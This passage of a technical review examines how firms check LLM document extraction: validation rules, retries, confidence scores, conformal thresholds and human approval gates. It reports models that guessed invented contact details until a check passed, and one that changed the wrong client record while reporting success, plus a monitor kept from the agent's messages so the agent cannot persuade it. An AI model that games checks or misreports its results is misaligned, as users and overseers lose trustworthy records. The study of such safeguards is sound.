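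The highest value accuracy by any model was 83.0 per cent on ordinary text, 67.2 per cent on text taken from page images and 23.7 per cent on meeting transcripts. Every model received plain text in all three cases, so the models' ability to process images or audio does not explain the decline. Singh and colleagues attribute it to the longer inputs.

These figures overstate the number of harmful errors, because the benchmark requires an exact match. It marks "United States" wrong if the expected answer is "American", and it marks the right items wrong if they are in a different order. GPT-5.4 scores 86.9 per cent on a softer measure that gives credit for shared words, but this measure understates harmful errors. One model wrote "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist", and the softer measure would give that answer partial credit despite the unsupported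 word.

The text questions also required models to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, which is harder than copying an invoice number. Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, whose model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth, so the ranking deserves some caution. However, the gap between format and content appears in every leading model.

When a schema is large, a model's output may not even match the required format. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to extract data from 35 documents, including loan agreements, CVs and company filings. When the schema was part of the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts produced a valid record. When they repeated the test with the suppliers' structured modes, which use constrained decoding, the number fell to 77.

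The CV schema explains most of the fall. Models had produced 26 valid records out of 42 with it, but all three suppliers' structured modes rejected it because each supports only some schema features. No model produced a valid record in either mode for the company filings, whose schema had 369 fields.

For other documents, the structured mode helped some models a lot. On research papers, the share of fields GPT-5.2 got right rose from 6.2 to 51.0 per cent, and GPT-5's share rose from zero to 32.3 per cent. But on loan agreements, GPT-5's share fell from 86.9 to 70.0 per cent. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the schema competes with the model's attention to the document, but they did not test this. The fall amounts to 22 fields, fewer than two agreements contain, so two failed documents could account for it.

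Ferguson and colleagues required identifiers to match exactly but allowed small differences in amounts, and they used another language model to check whether two names meant the same thing. Even with this lenient scoring, only 72.9 per cent of the fields in valid records were right. The researchers work for Contextual AI, which sells document-processing software, and they tested models from late 2025. A firm should try its own schema in both modes before choosing one, and might split a very large schema into several smaller ones.

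### Checking values against the page and each other

A schema contains no information about a particular invoice, so the next checks compare the extracted values with the document and with one another. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such checks add. "Neurosymbolic" means that a neural network extracts candidate values and fixed rules check them.

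The study used two public collections of receipts, CORD and SROIE, and relabelled them with a schema of 53 fields. Each extracted record had to pass three tests. It had to be machine-readable and contain all the required fields. Every value had to appear word for word in the text from a separate character recogniser. The amounts, from the individual items to the tax and the total, had to add up to within 0.5 per cent.

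The table shows the results for Ministral-8B, a small language model trained on correctly labelled receipts. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

| | CORD (%) | SROIE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts read entirely correctly, before any checks | 74.0 | 16.9 |
| Receipts that passed every check | 85.0 | 46.4 |
| Passed receipts that were entirely correct | 83.5 | 25.3 |
| All receipts that passed with at least one error | 14.0 | 34.7 |
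| Incorrect receipts that the checks stopped | 46 | 58 |

The checks stopped about half of the incorrect receipts. On SROIE, three out of four receipts that passed still contained an error, so a payment system could not treat a pass as proof that a record is right. Many of these errors are probably minor, since one wrong character in an item's name makes a whole receipt count as incorrect, and the values on the CORD receipts that passed had an F1 of 98.1 per cent.

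Requiring each value to appear on the page did little by itself. On SROIE it removed 39 per cent of the receipts, but the share of fully correct receipts among those left rose only from 16.9 to 19.7 per cent. The test is weak for short values, because a quantity such as 2 appears somewhere on almost any receipt. It can also reject a correct value if the character recogniser misread the page. It can catch a figure that a vision-language model has changed if the comparison text comes from a separate recogniser.

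Răduță and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which the software also looks for the value near a label such as "Amount Due". This would catch the delivery-note number entered in the order-number field. They work for FlowX.AI, which sells the system. The figures in their example are illustrative, so there is no measurement of how much the stricter version helps.

The rules also reject some correct records. The reference labels broke at least one rule on 3.5 per cent of the CORD receipts and 4.5 per cent of the SROIE receipts. Often the software had failed to distinguish a decimal comma from a thousands separator. Some receipts showed a discount that the schema could not represent, and a few shops had added up wrongly. Even an accurate record of such a receipt fails the check, so staff need to be able to accept records that break a rule.

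### Matching records and limiting actions

Checking whether an invoice is justified requires evidence from outside the invoice. Accountants use three-way matching, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. An invoice can be internally consistent and still bill for 20 brackets that never arrived, and this is the first check that would stop it. It works because different people made the three records. If the same model also reads a handwritten delivery note and turns an 80 into the expected 100, the match loses much of its value.

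When an agent changes a customer record, there is often no second document to compare the change against. The remaining checks are whether the user is allowed to make the change and whether the request is complete. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested such checks in a working business application that stores client records. They had built a layer called BAL between the language model and the application.

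The application's developers write a contract for every action that lists the fields, the permission needed, the validation rules and the function that makes the change. The model can choose only from the actions that the current user may take. BAL validates each request, prompts the user to clarify if a name matches several clients, and holds sensitive actions until the user confirms them. The application then makes the change through its ordinary code, which has its own checks.

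Sohail and Haider ran 25 scenarios twice, once with the full system and once without BAL's permission filter, validation and confirmation. The application's own checks stayed on in both runs. They chose GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, to show that safety did not depend on a strong one. The full system completed 23 tasks and made no incorrect changes to records. Without the three layers, it completed 17 tasks and changed two records it should not have.

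The table shows how often each layer stepped in.

| Layer | Full system | Without BAL's safety layers |
|---|---|---|
| BAL: permission filter | 3 | Off |
| BAL: validation | 2 | Off |
| BAL: held for confirmation | 6 | Off |
| Application: limits on whose records the user can reach | 2 | 3 |
| Application: permission check | 0 | 3 |
| Application: business rules | 0 | 2 |
| No layer: wrong record changed | 0 | 2 |

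The application's older checks did their intended job well, refusing all three actions the model tried that the user had no right to take. But the application accepted a note filed under the wrong client and a change to another client's data. The user had permission in both cases, and the requests were complete and correctly formatted.

In one scenario, the user asked to change the phone number for "John", but the database held three clients with that first name. Without BAL's layers, the model picked the wrong one and reported success. When the layers were added, the software returned all three names and the user chose. This safeguard counts matches, so it would not help if the search found only one John and the user meant somebody else. It also worked in only three of the four scenarios with an ambiguous name. In the fourth, the task remained unfinished, but no record changed.

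The system completed fewer tasks without the checks. It failed all four requests with an ambiguous name, all three that required several steps, and one routine request. Sohail and Haider think that the pause for confirmation gave the model a rhythm that multi-step work needs. A simpler explanation may be that the model sent all the actions in quick succession without the pause, and an invoice for a new client cannot succeed until the client's record exists.

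The trial covered one application and one model, with one run of each scenario. It shows that a wrong-record error can pass every check in a well-built application, but it is too small to estimate how often this happens, especially since Sohail and Haider designed many of the scenarios to provoke failures. They also built the system they tested.

### Figures that agree with each other

An arithmetic check works best when a system reads each figure separately. If an older document-reading system misreads a net amount of 1,000 as 1,100, it will probably still read the VAT as 200 and the total as 1,200, so the amounts won't add up. In a language model, each figure depends partly on the ones already written. After writing 1,100, the model may write 220 and 1,320 instead of the figures on the page. All three amounts would then be wrong but would still pass the check.

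The evidence that this happens is mostly indirect. The models that silently corrected handwritten equations show the same tendency within a single sum. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on records whose fields had to agree. For example, the stated number of facts had to match the number listed. Every record that reached these checks passed, but records with other faults never reached them, and the study did not measure whether the contents were correct. Correct records would also pass, so the result does not show whether the models got the contents right or only made the fields agree.

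*Invoice Information Extraction* (Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues, 2025) compared two systems on 102 invoices and checked their output against rules such as "net plus tax plus rounding equals gross". The system based on the document reader Docling passed 80 per cent of these checks, although only 63 per cent of its fields were correct. It got net and tax amounts right about 60 per cent of the time. If the 80 and 60 per cent figures refer to the same invoices, at least a fifth of the invoices passed with a wrong or missing amount.

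This shows that a correct sum is weak evidence of correct figures, but not that language models are the cause, since Docling relies mainly on layout analysis. The other system, which used a language model, got 94 per cent of fields right and passed 93 per cent of the checks, so its pass rate did not exceed its accuracy.

Checking software can create the same problem by itself. Hemmer and colleagues' program fills in missing amounts where it can, for instance by adding up the items to get a total, which then always agrees with the items. The program also skips any rule for which a value is missing, so, as they point out, a model that extracts only a few fields is less likely to break a rule than one that tries to extract them all.

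A firm can reduce the risk by separating values the model copied from values software calculated, and testing only the copied ones. It can also check that each amount appears on the page before adding them up. In the example above, 220 and 1,320 do not appear on the invoice, so this check would catch the error that the addition test missed.

### Retrying until the check passes

Many systems respond to a failed check by asking the model to try again. This is sensible when the fault is a missing bracket. When the model cannot read a value, each new attempt is another guess, and one of them may pass. If a check lets a wrong value through with probability p, and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

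1 − (1 − p)^k

A check that catches 90 per cent of garbled values lets 10 per cent through on the first attempt. If every retry produces another garbled value and the check still catches 90 per cent of them, one will have got through by the fourth attempt in about 34 per cent of cases.

Hemmer and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that records can pass the checks and still be wrong. They had another model, Pixtral-12B, read each CORD receipt once, without training it for the task. They then had it read each receipt 16 times with some randomness, and kept the most probable version that passed the checks. The share of receipts with a passing version rose from 44 to 83 per cent, but only 4.5 per cent of the passing receipts were entirely correct with one reading, and 3.6 per cent with 16. Out of 100 receipts, the extra readings produced 39 more passes and about one more correct record.

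On SROIE, the share of receipts that passed rose from 19.9 to 51.2 per cent, while the F1 of the passing receipts fell from 45.4 to 41.9 per cent. The model made each new attempt without being told what had gone wrong. A model that is told why it failed might do better, or it might learn what to write to pass.

In Sohail and Haider's trial, a user asked for a new client record for "Acme" without giving an email address or phone number, both of which were required. With BAL's validation on, the model received a list of the missing fields and asked the user for them. With validation off, the application returned only a general error, and the model guessed values until its third attempt succeeded. Sohail and Haider count this as a completed task. If the accepted contact details were guesses, though, the database now contains an invented email address or phone number that passed every check.

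Most repairs are harmless. In Verma's study, 75.7 per cent of first attempts were valid, and 948 of 973 runs finished after up to three retries per step. Much of the improvement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which put formatting marks around all 475 of its first attempts. Removing such marks does not change any value. Excluding that model, about 91 per cent of first attempts were valid.

Other repairs do change values. One rule in the study required identifiers to begin with a letter. For an entity named after a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue", which matched the name but broke the rule. To pass, the model has to alter a correct answer, and two runs may alter it differently. Length limits have a similar effect. A 417-character summary must be cut to fit a 400-character field, and the validator does not check whether the cut removed anything important.

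An error message can also reveal the range of acceptable answers. Fang, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers*, used language models to collect the designs of lasers built from layers a few nanometres thick. The models sometimes misplaced a decimal point, turning 3.8 nanometres into 0.38. Software checked each value against an allowed range and sent those outside it back to the model with the expected units and range. This may well prompt the model to reread the passage, but it would also help the model guess a value that passes. Fang and colleagues report no separate result for this step, so their study does not show which effect is larger.

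The evidence that retries cause harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that figures agree too well, though the retry evidence comes mainly from one small model tested on receipts. A cautious firm would allow automatic retries for formatting errors and send missing or contradictory values to a person. It would also log the number of attempts, because a record that passed only on the fourth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first.

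### Do good checks make the large model unnecessary?

Sohail and Haider conclude that safe execution depends mainly on architecture, not on better models. A permission filter works the same way whichever model is used, and when they replaced an earlier model, o3-mini, with GPT-4o-mini, they did not have to change any of their checks. Răduță and colleagues similarly argue that firms should deal with hallucination by building systems that limit the effects of a model's errors, instead of waiting for a model that makes none.

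Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, agree that validation matters more than the model, but they conclude that smaller, more easily understood models or ordinary programs can often do the core work once a firm has defined its goals well enough to test every result. They also warn that errors accumulate over several steps. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time at each of four steps gets all four right only 66 per cent of the time. This is a position paper without an experiment, and Benthall and Clark both work for Monitaur, which sells software for overseeing AI.

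Some of Hemmer and colleagues' results support rule checks. Ministral-8B reached an F1 of 77.4 per cent on CORD when trained only on outputs from the larger Pixtral-12B that passed every check. It scored 69.7 per cent when trained on all of Pixtral's outputs, and Pixtral itself scored 69.0. The gains were smaller for two other models and on SROIE, and the method still needed the larger model to produce the examples. The sales-call study, in which ordinary code took over the price calculations, gives similar support.

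Defenders of the architectural view can reply that recognising a bad answer is much easier than finding a good one. The VAT rule rejects a total of 1,020, but it cannot locate the total on a new supplier's invoice. A permission check cannot work out which fee a customer means by "the fee". Firms bought large models for these tasks, and they would not have needed to if a small program could do them.

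Benthall and Clark's best answer is that a firm in this position has ruled out some of the ways the result could be wrong, but has not validated it. In the Bounded Autonomy trial, for example, two requests changed the wrong record after the application had tested everything about them except whether they concerned the right client.

Both sides are right, but about different fields of the same record. If a rule determines the correct value, for example that a line total must equal price times quantity, software can calculate it and a model adds only risk. If the rules only exclude some wrong values, the firm still needs something to propose an answer, and some of the proposed answers will be wrong but still pass the checks. No rule in the application could have determined which of three clients named John the user meant, so the software had to ask.

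## Confidence scores and the decision to skip human review

An invoice can pass every rule check and still have the wrong due date. Having someone compare each record with its original would use up much of the time the software was meant to save. Firms instead reserve straight-through processing, in which an item goes from receipt to completion without human review, for the items most likely to be right and send the rest to staff. To tell the two groups apart, the software needs a score that tends to be higher for correct values than for wrong ones.

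### What the old threshold meant

LeCun (2005) describes a cheque reader that banks began using in 1996 and that read an estimated 10 per cent of all cheques written in the United States. It compared its best interpretation of the amount with the competing ones and rejected the cheque if the resulting confidence score was too low. It read 50 per cent of amounts correctly, rejected 49 per cent and misread 1 per cent, and later steps in the process could detect the misreadings.

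Two measures describe such a system:

coverage = accepted items / all items

selective risk = wrong accepted items / accepted items

The cheque reader had 51 per cent coverage and a selective risk of 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually selective risk.

A score of 0.85 is useful only because someone has measured how often the system errs above that score. It does not by itself mean that 85 per cent of such items are right, so a firm that replaces the system has to measure again. A language model asked for its confidence generates a number from 0 to 100 as text, just as it generates the answer. The number looks like the old score, which makes it tempting to skip the new measurement. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns from its training text how people express certainty,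 but not how reliable those expressions are.

A model's stated confidence can be far from its actual performance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open problems in geometry. On average it put its chance of success at 61.7 per cent, but it succeeded on 10.3 per cent. It tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve, so its scores were somewhat informative. Research mathematics is an extreme case, but in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) also found that models were overconfident on average across a range of tasks, though underconfident on the easiest ones. If documents follow the same pattern, a confidence score of 90 per cent will more often be wrong on a faded receipt than on a clean invoice.

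The reliability of stated confidence also varies between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25 per cent each time would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103. Five models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25 per cent or above 80 per cent.

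Confidence scores from some small models are almost useless for deciding which outputs can skip human review. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A firm that kept its old cut-off of 0.85 with such a model would accept almost all of its outputs without review.

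### Stated confidence, token probability and repetition

A firm can also compute a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, usually by averaging their logarithms. Or the firm can ask the model the same question several times and count how many answers agree, a method called self-consistency.

The usual measure for comparing such signals is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compared all three signals on 267 invoice fields extracted by GPT-4o, which got about 27 per cent of them wrong.

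| Signal | AUROC | An error it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | Any error the model describes as certain |
| Average token probability | 0.705 | A clear reading of the wrong text |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.744 | An error the model makes every time |

Token probabilities indicate how predictable the text was to the model. If the model mistakes the delivery date for the invoice date, it may still assign every digit a high probability. Suppliers of commercial models also often withhold these probabilities, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note.

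Repeating the reading catches errors that vary. If the model randomly misreads a smudged digit one time in five, the chance that it does so five times in a row is 0.2^5, or about 0.03 per cent, so disagreement among the answers will usually expose the problem. But if the model always mistakes the date in the page footer for the invoice date, all five answers agree and the wrong date gets the highest possible score. Five readings also cost five times as much as one, and they give too few possible scores for fine adjustment.

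Kumar's results suggest that token probabilities may still help to detect errors. A classifier trained on labelled invoices to predict errors from 14 statistics about the model's token probabilities, such as the lowest one in each answer, reached an AUROC of 0.880. It also received the type of field, so some of the gain may have come from knowing which fields are difficult. A classifier that used character-recognition confidence instead did slightly better, at 0.896. The best version, at 0.928, combined these signals with a comparison of the model's answers to two differently worded requests. One asked for each field by name, which tends to make the model invent missing values, and the other asked what the document contained, which tends to make it overlook inconspicuous values. The test was small, and Kumar works for Perfios, a financial software company.

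### Setting a threshold on held-out cases

Even a good score needs a threshold, and the firm has to choose it without knowing the errors in future documents. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide a method that works with any model and any score. It belongs to a family of techniques often called conformal, which use held-out cases to give statistical guarantees without assuming anything about how the model works. Suppose a firm wants at most 5 per cent of accepted fields to be wrong:

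1. It sets aside documents that nobody has used to train or adjust the system, and staff establish the correct value of each field.
2. The system reads these documents and scores every field.
3. Before looking at the results, the firm lists the thresholds it will try, from strictest to loosest. It also decides what chance of being misled by luck it can accept, say 10 per cent.
4. At each threshold it counts the accepted fields, n, and the errors among them, k. It then calculates the probability that a system with a true error rate of exactly 5 per cent would make k errors or fewer.
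5. If that probability is 10 per cent or less, the threshold passes and the firm tries the next one. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

The probability in the fourth step is

p = Σ C(n, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(n − i), for i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i fields from n. With 500 held-out fields, the results might look like this:

| Threshold | Fields accepted | Errors among them | Observed error rate (%) | p | Result |
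|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.04 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.06 | Pass |
| 0.85 | 300 | 12 | 4.0 | 0.26 | Fail |

The firm would use a threshold of 0.90, which gives 40 per cent coverage. The 0.85 threshold fails even though its observed error rate is below the target, because a system with a true error rate of 5 per cent would do that well by chance about a quarter of the time. Stricter targets need much more data. Even with no errors, the firm needs 45 accepted fields to support a target of 5 per cent and 460 for 0.5 per cent.

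If the firm follows the procedure, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the true selective risk is within the target. This guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but a poor score lowers coverage, perhaps to zero.

The guarantee assumes that future documents come from the same population as the held-out ones, so new document types or a model update can invalidate it. It also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten fields from one blurred invoice are not independent, because the same blur can cause errors in all of them, so 500 fields from 50 invoices provide less information about future errors than 500 fields from 500 invoices.

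The guarantee also does not cover each supplier separately. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that an average guarantee can hold even when all the errors fall in one group. A firm could meet its 5 per cent target while misreading most invoices from one small supplier. Calibrating each group separately would prevent this, but every group would then need its own labelled cases.

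### OCBC's combined score

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), from a team at the Singapore bank OCBC, describes a system that combines this kind of threshold with a better confidence score. The team tested it on three public collections: 500 real invoices from DocILE, 200 synthetic invoices from FATURA, and 200 advertising order forms from VRDU. Two VLMs, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, extracted the fields, and a separate character recogniser found each word's position on the page.

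The system describes each extracted value with 34 measurements in three groups. The perception group covers legibility, including the sharpness of the image around the value, the height of the print, and how far the VLM's reading differs from the character recogniser's. It also includes the VLM's stated confidence. The layout group compares the value's position with the positions of the same field on up to 50 similar past documents. The system measures position from the nearest label instead of the edge of the page, so a shifted or resized scan gives the same result. The validation group covers formats, check digits, sums, and whether the second VLM gives the same value.

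A model built from many small decision trees uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the value is correct. It is trained on fields already marked right or wrong. The gate accepts the field if the probability is above the calibrated threshold. If the two VLMs disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher probability.

The VLMs' stated confidence and the agreement among five of their answers had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74. The combined score had an AUROC of at least 0.91 in every test and 0.997 on FATURA. The table shows how many fields each method could accept. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Qwen and the second for Gemini.

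| | DocILE (%) | FATURA (%) | VRDU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted fields that were correct | 51.7 / 53.8 | 60.2 / 63.9 | 63.3 / 63.7 |
| Accepted at a 10% error target, stated confidence | 1.6 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 7.0 | 2.9 / 0.1 |
| Accepted at 10%, combined score, one VLM | 39.3 / 42.6 | 66.3 / 70.5 | 60.5 / 66.9 |
| Accepted at 10%, combined score, both VLMs | 49.4 | 72.3 | 70.8 |
| Accepted at 5%, combined score, one VLM | 20.7 / 21.4 | 62.4 / 66.6 | 25.7 / 35.9 |
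| Accepted at 5%, combined score, both VLMs | 28.1 | 68.4 | 41.3 |

At the 10 per cent target, coverage was 0.1 to 7.0 per cent with stated confidence and 49 to 72 per cent with the full system. AUROC can be a misleading guide to coverage. Qwen's stated confidence on DocILE had an AUROC of 0.736, clearly better than chance, but the bank could accept only 1.6 per cent of fields because too many of the values with the very highest scores were wrong.

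One of the team's examples is the footer error that repetition would miss. On a broadcaster's order confirmation, Gemini gave the print date, 08/06/2020, as the issue date and stated a confidence of 99.5 per cent. The date was legible and in a valid format, but issue dates rarely appear in a footer, so the combined score was only 0.083. Qwen found the right date, which scored 0.943. In each of the four published examples, one of the two VLMs was right, so the examples don't show what happens when both make the same mistake.

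Jin and colleagues also calculated how much each group of measurements moved the score. Layout accounted for 49 per cent, perception for 39 per cent and validation for 12 per cent. Within validation, agreement between the two VLMs had a strong effect. The fixed rules added little because the wrong values were well formed and the documents had no codes with check digits. These shares describe how the trained model used its inputs, so a bank can't work out from them how many more errors it would accept if it left a group out.

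The number of similar past layouts was the most influential single measurement. A VLM can read a new supplier's invoice without a template, but under this score the invoice will often still go to a person because few past layouts resemble it. Jin and colleagues reply that most of a bank's documents follow recurring layouts, and that a new layout becomes familiar after a few examples. They also expect banks to have enough approved documents to train on, and to keep collecting labels through routine sample checks. The test used public collections instead of OCBC's documents, so it doesn't show whether either expectation holds at OCBC.

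### Why coverage has a ceiling

No score can accept more correct values than the VLM extracted. If a share c of the fields is correct and the firm allows a selective risk r, coverage can't exceed

c / (1 − r)

For Qwen on FATURA, with 60.2 per cent correct and a 10 per cent target, the limit is 66.9 per cent. The system accepted 66.3 per cent, so a better score would have added almost nothing, and only a more accurate VLM would help. For Qwen on DocILE at a 5 per cent target, the limit is 54.4 per cent and the system accepted 20.7. On real invoices, the score itself still holds coverage back. (Kumar's paper includes a headline combination of accuracy and coverage that exceeds this limit, which is another reason to treat its results with care.)

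The share of correct fields is low partly because the marking was strict. Names had to match exactly apart from capitals, accents and punctuation, so "Cumulus-Lake Charles KYKZ-FM" counted as wrong when the expected vendor was "Cumulus-Lake Charles". Some errors among the accepted fields are probably just as harmless, but a wrong account number would misdirect a payment. The study gives no separate error rate for fields where a mistake would have that effect.

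### From a wrong field to a wrong invoice

A 10 per cent error target is loose for payments. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled results from studies published between 1978 and 2008. The share of fields with errors was 0.29 per cent when one person typed in the data, 0.14 per cent when two people did so independently, and 0.74 per cent with optical scanning. These figures come mostly from copying forms, which is easier than finding the right date on an unfamiliar invoice. When staff had to find information in medical records, the error rate was 6.57 per cent. The rate for a bank's clerks might fall anywhere between these figures, all of which are below 10 per cent.

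An invoice with ten fields is wrong if any one of them is wrong. If errors in different fields are independent and each accepted field has an error rate of e, the share of fully accepted invoices with at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)^10

| Error rate per field (%) | Ten-field invoices with at least one error (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.29 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1 |

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a bad scan can spoil several fields at once. This clustering would reduce the number of invoices affected. If the fields on each invoice were either all right or all wrong, an error rate of 10 per cent per field would affect only 10 per cent of invoices. The actual share lies between that and the 65 per cent expected if errors were independent, and even 10 per cent would be hard to defend in a payments department.

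Coverage also falls when it is counted by invoice rather than by field, because an invoice can skip review entirely only if the system accepts all ten fields. At the 49.4 per cent coverage on DocILE, fewer than one invoice in a thousand would qualify if the decisions were independent. Familiar layouts should do much better, since the system is likely to accept many of their fields together, but Jin and colleagues report coverage only by field. On real invoices, the system is therefore better suited to showing staff which fields to check than to replacing their review. A firm could also set a very strict threshold for amounts and account numbers and a looser one for postal addresses.

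### Reading the model's internal states

The signals OCBC added come from outside the model. Another approach uses the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these states whether the answer is wrong. If the probe predicts an error, the system abstains, meaning it withholds the answer, and can pass the item to a person.

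A probe can succeed where stated confidence fails because the two seem to draw on different information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' internal states contain a fairly accurate estimate of whether they are right, but that this estimate is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. When the researchers adjusted the internal states to make stated confidence follow the estimate, stated confidence became substantially more accurate.

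In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao and colleagues applied probes to VLMs that answer questions about text in images and videos. They trained a separate probe on each layer, or stage of processing, and took a majority vote of the five best. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this led to the right decision, answering when correct and abstaining when wrong, in 75.0 per cent of cases, compared with 66.9 per cent for token probability, 64.6 per cent for repetition and 60.4 per cent for stated confidence. They report an average gain of 7.6 per cent over the best alternative across the two models they tested, but for the second model, Gemma 3 12B, the lead over repetition was only about one percentage point.

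The signal was usually strongest in the middle layers and weaker near the output. Yao and colleagues see this as support for earlier findings that training a model to be helpful in conversation distorts its confidence in the last layers. That distortion would also help explain why the probabilities of the final tokens are a poor guide.

Probes often transferred badly to other material. Qwen's probes trained on questions about charts, maps and web pages made the right decision in only 53.7 per cent of cases from the other three collections, compared with 68.0 per cent for repetition, which needs no training. Probes trained on the most varied collection did better than repetition, at 66.8 per cent against 63.1. A firm using probes would therefore need labelled errors from a wide range of its own documents.

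A firm using probes would also need access to the model's internal states, which suppliers of rented models rarely provide. Because those states differ between models, the firm would have to retrain its probes whenever it changed models.

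## Human approval gates

A firm that sends doubtful records to its staff still depends on what they notice. Approval gates traditionally guarded against fraud, mistakes and employees who exceeded their authority, problems that often leave visible signs in the document. A clerk who invents a supplier cannot pay it without a colleague's approval, and the colleague may also notice an extra zero or a sum above the clerk's limit.

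A model's mistake may leave no visible sign in the proposal it submits for approval. For example, "Refund €150, parcel arrived damaged, within policy" reads the same whether the parcel belonged to this customer or to another with the same surname. The approver now has to catch wrong proposals that look plausible and come with fluent justifications.

### What the approver needs to see

For that refund, the approver needs the customer's message and the order. The screen should also show the exact action with its arguments, such as the account and amount, and the alternatives the model rejected, such as the other customer.

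Most agents show much less. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some ask only "Allow this action?", and most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents that work with users' files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the program contains.

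The firm's own software should build the description that the approver sees from the tool call, because an agent that has picked the wrong customer will describe the refund as if it had picked the right one. Anthropic does something similar with the model that checks the actions of Claude Code, its programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this checker never receives the agent's own messages, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. Adding those messages and the results of tool calls made the checker worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A persuasive explanation could well mislead a human approver too.

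### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without checking it independently, and complacency is the tendency to rely on the system and monitor it less closely. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on aviation, medicine and the military. The review explained both tendencies as problems of attention. People with several things to do give less attention to the part the machine seems to handle. If the machine is right 98 times in 100, this is often a sensible use of time, so the habit is hard to train away.

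*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving the refund to the wrong customer. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem the system did not flag, such as a delivery the agent never moved. Neither an approval gate nor transaction validation can catch a step the agent never proposed.

### How many errors people catch

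*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to invoice checking. In it, 2,784 online workers saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. The workers caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented values, such as a figure with two digits confused, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to apply the definitions printed below the table. Spotting a refund that breaks a policy is more like this last case, because the approver has to understand the rule as well as find the number.

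The workers judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. Four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57 per cent. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. People with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did. Some workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures than the others did. They let more errors through but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy barely changed. Many approval screens likewise require a form to refuse but only one click to approve.

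Experts also miss many errors, especially small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers falsified some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts check the AI's ratings. The experts detected 29 per cent of ratings that were two points off, 41 per cent of those three points off and 55 per cent of those four points off.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the lowest rate of people catching dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

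Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most permission prompts with that checker. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Still, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the checker missed, about 5 per cent. A firm that added such reviewers after the checker would therefore gain less than their overall catch rate suggests.

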